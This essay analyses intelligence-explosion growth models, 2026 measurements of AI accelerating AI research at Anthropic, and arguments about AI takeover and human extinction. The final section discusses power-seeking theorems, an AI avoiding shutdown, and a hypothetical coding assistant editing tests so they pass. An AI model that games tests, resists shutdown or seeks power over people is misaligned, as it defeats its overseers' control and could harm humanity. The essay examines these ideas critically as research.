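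Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, which is as much a problem for people who predict exponential growth in it as for Thorstad. But the objection does identify a gap in the argument for exponential growth, because an AI that runs a thousand times more efficiently need not be a thousand times more able in any useful sense.

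Thorstad's final point is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is a reasonable standard for the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The claim that there will be a shorter burst of growth is less extraordinary, and such a burst might still be enough for a takeover.

### A growth model

Bostrom expressed the rate at which AI improves as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Forecasting with this formula requires specifying how both change as AI improves. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad argues that Bostrom's reasons for expecting the difficulty to stay low are too weak to support a prediction of such growth.

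Economists have a version whose terms they can estimate. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do. Then

growth rate of A = k × E × A^(−1/r)

where E is research effort, k is a constant and r is the returns to research, or how many times A doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. The term A^(−1/r) expresses the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With r at 2, each doubling of A takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. With r at 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much.

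While people do the research, E rises only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does the research, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Each doubling then takes 2^(−(1−1/r)) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and slows down if r is below 1.

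Suppose the first doubling takes two months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 days | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 weeks | 13 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9½ months | 49 months |

An initial doubling time of two months is a strong assumption. Davidson and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, which means doubling every seven and a half months. To start at two months, automation must already have made software progress almost four times as fast. At the old pace, ten doublings would take more than six years. Starting from two months, they would take less time even at r = 0.8, where progress gradually slows. So a feedback loop that slows down could still produce several years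 of very fast progress.

The model includes no limit on efficiency. With r at 2, efficiency becomes infinite before the end of the seventh month, which is impossible, so some factor missing from the equation must stop the growth.

Training time is missing too. A tenth doubling can't take three days if the company has to train a new model to benefit from it. One training run can include several improvements, so a doubling can take less than the usual three months. But if no doubling can take less than one month, ten doublings take 11 months instead of 7 at r = 2, and still about 13 at r = 1.2. Once training time limits the pace, a higher r makes little difference. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added the training needed to apply software improvements to their forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland also co-wrote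 *AI 2027*.

The largest omission is how gains in efficiency translate into ability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each recent generation of OpenAI's GPT models has taken about a thousand times more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) than the one before. If that relationship holds, all ten doublings in the table would produce only one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the trillionfold limit on software would allow about four. That jump was large, but nobody knows how many such jumps lie between an AI that matches human researchers and superintelligence.

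### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over some past period. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts recent growth in efficiency at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in research staff at about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures are about 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07.

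Other researchers have used records from computer vision (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025), chess programs (Ege Erdil and colleagues, 2024), and both language models and vision (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025). Tadepalli compares the results.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
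| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above 1, but most ranges include values above and below it, so the evidence is compatible with either an explosion or a loop that slows down from the start.

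Davidson and Houlden also guessed that there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. At recent rates, three years of progress is about a thousandfold gain in effective compute, the same as the ten doublings above. Their guess is therefore close to the upper rows of the growth table, and they consider a compression of more than ten years unlikely.

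All of this treats research as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people hold up the research. If only capability improves, the same chips supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

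The estimate of returns for capability is 3.45, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. This is far above the threshold of 1, though its range is also wide. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, only just above the threshold. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, 49% of the runs produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges come from noisy data on past progress.

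The rate of efficiency growth accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and estimates of it differ by a factor of ten or more. In one of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools, nearly all the gains in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the model, and only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. Taken alone, that estimate would put r at about 0.1. It matters because a software explosion is supposed to happen on a fixed stock of chips, where methods that help only in ever larger training runs would contribute much less than they did in the past.

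### When chips are the limit

Companies were acquiring more chips as well as more researchers during the periods these estimates cover. If the chips produced some of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. AIs that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. How much this compute bottleneck slows an explosion depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments.

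Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With K for the chips used in experiments and L for the labour of researchers, human or AI, Whitfill and Wu write research effort as

E = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

and γ sets the importance of chips. If σ is high, a clever team can choose its experiments better and get by with few of them. If σ is zero, every idea needs its own share of chips, and extra researchers just wait in a queue.

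Suppose chips and researchers have equal weight, the chips stay fixed, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold. Research effort then rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, about 32-fold if σ is 1, and less than twofold if σ is 0.5.

The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. When σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simple model. When σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2, which is higher than any central estimate in the table. When σ is below 1, the chips cap research effort, so an explosion can happen only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

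The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, which means that chips replace researchers easily.

But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near the frontier needed more chips each year. In their second specification, Whitfill and Wu therefore count how many such experiments a company can afford instead of how many chips it has. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable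 from zero.

The two results lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments a company could run almost constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that chips would cap research effort.

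Even with better software, the number of chips still limits research. Better software reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it also makes the best model a company can train more advanced, so a frontier experiment still takes up the same share of the chips. A growing ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones would help. If AI researchers became steadily better at this than people are, a fixed stock of chips would support more research every month.

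In the worst case, σ is zero and the stock of chips stays fixed, so research effort doesn't grow at all. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling again takes two months, ten doublings take about 12 years at r = 2, compared with 7 months in the simple model, and nearly 70 years at r = 1.2, compared with 13 months. Real companies would go on buying chips, so progress would be faster, but its speed would depend on how quickly factories could supply them.

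Past data may also be a poor guide because no laboratory has ever had a thousand times more researchers than its chips could keep busy. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He calls the speed of the loop one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking and says it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". The METR researchers examined several possible bottlenecks, including training data and experiments, but didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but a scenario still has to specify a rate.

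### The numbers a scenario has to give

Someone who wants an intelligence explosion to count as a mechanism has to supply these figures, or ranges for them:

- the share of AI research that AI does when the explosion begins, and which of the three loops it runs through
- the time the first doubling of efficiency takes
- the value of r, and how it changes as the easy improvements run out
- how many chips are available for experiments, and how far extra thinking can replace them
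- the shortest time in which a new model can go into use
- the number of doublings between human-level AI research and superintelligence, and the number possible before software reaches its ceiling

Suppose AI has replaced all the researchers at one company and the loop runs through software alone. The first doubling takes two months, r stays at 1.2, and no doubling can take less than a month. Chips don't hold research back, and superintelligence is twenty doublings away, well below the ceiling. The first ten doublings take 13 months and the next ten take a month each, so the explosion lasts just under two years. If r is 0.8 instead, the same twenty doublings take 27 years.

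## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

The growth table in the previous section starts with software efficiency doubling in two months, almost four times as fast as in the recent past. In 2026 outsiders got their first close look at how near Anthropic has come to that pace. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

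METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes played a part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

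AP (2026) described the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covers well-specified tasks, and METR calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

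### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is a benchmark index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original to place models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a mathematics index with matching units. For a model of ability θ and a question of difficulty b,

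ln(odds of a correct answer) = a × (θ − b)

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting this equation to thousands of results yields a score for every model. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, 150. As with chess ratings, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor.

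METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for statistical noise but not for the choice of method. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

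METR notes that Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests, which leaves fewer hard questions to distinguish one model from the next. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty when they tested public models for METR. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they found that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Progress at Anthropic has very probably sped up, but the published figures are compatible with anything from a slight gain to nearly a tripling.

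### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

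Those are some of the numbers needed to work out whether the feedback loop will speed up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment for anyone thinking about an intelligence explosion, and readers have to take METR's word for it. METR adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

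There are reasons to trust METR's word, and some to discount it slightly. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for data analysis. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic and declined the resulting job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

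### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

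In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version, thinks Anthropic already meets it. The central estimate narrowly supports her, but the interval around 1.9 extends well above and below 2. METR's figures would fall short if AI's contribution alone had to reach 2.

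*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

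Faster research does not necessarily mean immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR does not automatically endorse Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

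### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. A model's capability depends on training compute and software efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra speed. For total progress to double, software must then improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or two and a half times as fast if software used to contribute two-thirds.

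Taken at face value, this puts Anthropic close to the growth table's starting point. A speedup of 2.5 to 3 times would shorten a doubling time of 7.5 months to between 2.5 and 3 months.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes software progress proportional to the square root of labour. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she assumes software progress is two to three times faster, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. She guesses that the labour multiplier today is about ten, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.

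Other evidence on labour is lower or hard to interpret:

- Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a twelvefold gain.
- In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents put the median gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, and gave reasons to doubt even that.
- Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.
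- From the same code figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that researchers' output more than doubled, if the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree.

In April, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely. Like Cotra, he defined the gain as how much faster people would have to work without AI to get as much done. Either the gain grew enormously in seven months or one of these estimates is badly wrong.

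Some of the gap may come from researchers having more chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers became much more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more of these chips. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain, and AI's share of Anthropic's whole acceleration falls below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but chips for experiments are a separate input.

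Under Cotra's assumptions, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour if research chips stay on their old trend, but only three times if the chips triple as well. A company can add research chips faster for a while by moving them from other uses or spending more, but it can't keep doing so without more chip factories. The part of the acceleration that came from extra chips is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

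### Extrapolating to superintelligence

Cotra's post is best known for its extrapolation to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding. Cotra states this assumption and calls the extrapolation naive.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose AI progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace rises smoothly, doubling with every amount of progress that used to take two years. The first such amount takes about nine months, the second about four and the third about two. Progress that would have taken six years at the old pace therefore takes 15 months. If the pace stays at double, it takes three years.

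If superintelligence requires twelve years' worth of progress instead of six, it arrives less than two months later in the compounding version but three years later in the steady version. Anyone who accepts compounding can therefore be very unsure how much progress superintelligence requires and still expect it soon.

METR's data cover a single year of faster progress, which is too short to establish that the pace will keep doubling. Cotra's model of research does not guarantee it either. She weights labour and chips equally, which means that r, the returns to research, has to exceed 2 for the pace to keep doubling on a fixed stock of chips. The central estimates of r are all below 2, so the AI researchers would have to get better as well as more numerous.

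In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought divides the AI research feedback loop into three links: how much extra research labour a better model provides, how much extra research effort that labour produces, and how much that effort improves models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, but he has raised his estimate of the third only a little. The compute bottleneck affects the second link. He concludes that a doubling of speed driven by labour rules out the view that chips were already the binding limit, but that chips could still become the limit later.

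Davidson bases this on his belief that only labour had sped up. If Tadepalli is right about research chips, the past year is weaker evidence against a bottleneck than Davidson supposed. Davidson is strongly persuaded that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards, which he says "still could go either way".

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

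The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, was more impressed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, assuming AI accounts for 80% of the increase over the old rate. Less than three months earlier, the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%.

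The forecasters reacted by moving their dates, and all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

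| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
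| Keep only the runs of the project's full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The five dates are close together, but the methods behind them aren't independent. All of them project recent trends in AI progress or automation, mostly at Anthropic, and several use the same Anthropic index or staff reports. The earliest date comes from a model in which the observed acceleration was very unlikely. Discarding more than 96% of its runs leaves only those that happened to be fast. This is reasonable if the model has the right structure but the wrong settings, and misleading if the structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast moved later.

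Their earlier record gives reason for some caution about dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared their published scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. They revised this to about 75% by July, when they had more data. The best score on a well-known programming test reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they expected, to about $20 billion a year.

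In February they also judged that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario required. On their reading of METR's figures, the speedup is now five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind the scenario on benchmarks but ahead on the speedup, which drives the scenario's later events, so the 75% grade doesn't negate November's surprising result. But an estimate that goes from behind to ahead within a year is either tracking very rapid change or very noisy.

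### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry in April, about halfway through the year of faster progress that METR measured. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

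The large acceleration owed much to a new way of building models and need not have come from AI doing the research. METR's comparison is also complicated by its reference period, March 2024 to October 2025, which begins before reasoning models appeared. Slow progress early in that period makes later progress look faster, and METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the ways it could be wrong. The three measures that accelerated mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on them intensively. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, gave models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools.

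A test of research judgement would bear more directly on the compute bottleneck. It could give AI models and human experts the same open problems and compare how much computing each used for experiments. An AI that reached the same result with half as many experiments would have partly made up for limited computing with better judgement, as an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require. But that result might not carry over to a frontier laboratory, where deciding which problems to work on for the next two years takes a harder kind of judgement and experiments may leave less room for error.

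### Improvement under human direction

Klainerman, whose doubts about self-sustaining loops the previous section described, would not see any of this as evidence of one. He writes that improving components under human direction is "a radically different achievement" from a process that sustains its own improvement. He counts a system as under human direction even when it proposes and tests its own modifications, if its designers set its goals and the tests it must pass. He expects major improvements that need new ideas or fundamental design changes to remain human work for the foreseeable future.

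As an account of Anthropic in October 2026, this agrees well with METR's finding that people direct the research and AI makes them much faster. It is less secure as a forecast, given recent results in Klainerman's own subject, mathematics. In September OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A month later it released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, including work on three more of the seven. Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct but replies that proving theorems in established fields is the favourable case for AI, since people have already formulated the questions and developed the concepts. In his view, AI has not shown that it can create new concepts and new fields.

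Even if Klainerman's distinction holds, much of AI research resembles the favourable case. The goal of getting a higher score from the same amount of computing is well defined, a large literature supplies techniques to combine, and an experiment shows whether a change worked. His objection applies more strongly to the later part of Cotra's extrapolation, where the pace has to keep doubling long after the familiar ideas have run out.

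All this evidence bears on the second of the seven questions a complete scenario must answer, how fast capability grows and what limits it. One company's starting pace has now been measured, with wide error bars, and there is some sign that AI is increasing it. We don't yet know whether the increase compounds. Benchmark scores and research speeds don't help answer the third to seventh questions: what a more capable system would aim at, why its aim would require anyone's death, how it would gain control of factories and armies, whether rivals could stop it, and who would be left alive. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 dates only the start of the first of the three durations, the time from human-level AI research to superintelligence.

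## What the AI would be aiming at, and why that would mean killing people

People who expect an AI to kill everyone base their argument on its optimisation target, the outcome its choices tend to bring about, and rarely suppose that it would be malicious. This target can differ both from what the developers rewarded in training and from what a user asks for.

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever its programs pass automatic tests. A customer then asks it to fix a fault in a payment system. If it fixes the fault, nobody can tell whether it was aiming for working software or passed tests, because both aims lead to the same actions. The difference appears when the assistant finds it can pass the tests more easily by editing them. If it does so, it has departed from what the customer wanted without any wish to harm the customer. It may also have no single target,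 and aim for one outcome when it is being tested and another in ordinary use.

### The paper clip maker

Bostrom's paper clip maker shows that an AI can kill people through indifference, because its goal gives it no reason to avoid using up the planet they live on. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we are safe because a machine has no reason to hate us.

Bostrom's example gives the AI an aim that never changes, that more resources always serve better, and that puts no value on people. The conclusion depends on all three features, and the example doesn't show that real systems would have such an aim. An AI that wants ten thousand paper clips and then stops would have little use for a planet's resources. Bostrom replied that even a limited order could be dangerous, because the AI could never be certain it had made the right number and might keep building instruments to check. But that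 follows only if the AI values a tiny gain in certainty above everything that would be lost by checking.

Companies train today's models on a vast amount of human writing and then on many kinds of task. The result is a mixture of tendencies that nobody can list, rather than a drive to maximise one quantity. But MIRI's case for extinction rests on most goals having similar consequences, so the goal doesn't have to be a silly one.

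### From almost any goal to power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. As a case for extinction, the argument has six steps:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI will steer towards some long-term outcome.
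2. That outcome could be almost anything, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
3. For most such outcomes, continued operation, an unchanged goal and more resources improve the chance of success.
4. The AI will therefore pursue these things.
5. It will pursue them far enough to take control away from people.
6. Once it has control, the best way to serve its goal will leave no room for people.

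The second step is only about what is possible. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so this step doesn't show that those goals will be unconnected to what the developers wanted.

The third step is the most secure, but the inference from it to the fourth is questionable. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom claims in a single sentence both that certain things would help an agent reach most goals and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. The first claim can be true without the second. A stolen million pounds would help most people with most of their projects, but few try to steal it, because they have other values and might get caught.

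The fifth step requires an AI that seeks power very strongly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care a little about people in other countries. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also hold back when their rivals can retaliate, and a superintelligence might have no rivals that could. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), reviews the defences of Omohundro's and Bostrom's idea and finds none strong enough to support the conclusion that AI would disempower humanity.

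### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The most rigorous of those defences is mathematical. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, describes the world as a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as it can. The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward that an optimal agent could collect from there, taken over many possible reward functions. An agent that starts in a high-power state could do well whichever reward function it has.

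Write F(s) for the possible futures open to an agent in state s. Thorstad states the main theorem like this: if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for any discount rate γ from 0 up to but not including 1,

Power(s, γ) ≥_most Power(s′, γ).

The discount rate sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. "Most" means that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour s as favour s′.

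A small case shows why this holds. Suppose an agent must end up in one of four states and stay there. One state is being switched off, and the agent can reach the other three only by avoiding that. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the largest reward in six of them, so avoiding it is best in the other 18, or three-quarters of cases. The original theorem guaranteed only half. Turner's follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proves the three-quarters figure for a map of this shape, and suggests that in the game Pac-Man perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

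The proof relies only on counting reward functions and doesn't assume a survival instinct, which is a real advance on saying that an AI "would obviously" want to stay on. But the count ignores which reward functions training tends to produce. Even a million-to-one majority among possible goals means little if developers can reliably instill the one they want. The follow-up paper extends the result from optimal agents to a wider class of decision-makers, but applying it to trained models still requires an argument that they belong to that class and that their goals are distributed in the way the result requires.

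"Power" also has a weak meaning here. In the four-state example, the agent keeps its options open and takes nothing from anyone. The fifth step requires a further argument that keeping options open means taking away other people's. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and keeping more choices for later, but finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. The bias towards leaving less to chance can discourage a takeover attempt, because an attempt that may fail leaves a great deal to chance. The same bias favours an attempt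 if the AI expects people to retrain it next month, because doing nothing then also leaves a lot to chance.

### Why a takeover would kill people, and why it might not

Writers give three reasons why an AI that had taken control might then kill people, and the reasons imply different timings.

The first reason is that people are a threat. They could switch the AI off or, as Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?*, build a second superintelligence to compete with it. This reason is strongest during the takeover and just after it, when the AI has the least control. An AI with complete control could deal with the threat by keeping people away from computers.

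Another reason to kill people would be to take the resources they use, including land, energy and the matter in their bodies. These amounts are tiny compared with what the solar system contains, but Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would take the living world's energy as well as the sun's, as long as the living world's was worth the effort of collecting.

People could also die as a side effect. An AI that covered the planet with industry might make it too hot to live on, without ever making a decision about people. Because this requires industry on a planetary scale, extinction would come at the end of a long expansion unless the industry grew very rapidly.

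An AI might still spare people, because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The people it spared might have to live in shelters on a ruined planet.

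Even if sparing people took few resources, the AI would need a reason to do it, and Greenblatt suggests three. The AI might have picked up some slight concern for people in training. It might spare them as part of a trade, either with humans whose help it still needs or, much more speculatively, with other civilisations that care what happens to humans. Or it might suspect that it is in a simulation where someone is judging how it treats humans.

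Yudkowsky has replied that an AI wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. Earth catches just under half a billionth of the sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he would not hand over $77 because a stranger pointed out how little he would miss it. This refutes the argument that relies only on how few resources the AI would give up, but not Greenblatt's, because Arnault might well spend $77 on something he cared about slightly.

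So people's survival would depend on the AI's slight concern for them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, free people are not the most efficient means to almost any end, so an AI with odd preferences would find something that satisfied those preferences better. Trade wouldn't protect people either, because once machines do every job more cheaply, the AI gains more by using the land and energy that people live on than by buying their labour. An AI that still depended on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but on this view it wouldn't depend on them for long.

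### Greenblatt's estimates

If AI systems that go badly against their developers' intentions take over, Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He calls these numbers guesses on a very speculative topic.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
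| An active wish to kill people or alter them against their will | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, or holding on to power afterwards | 25% of people on average | 5% |
| All causes | About half of people on average | About 25% |

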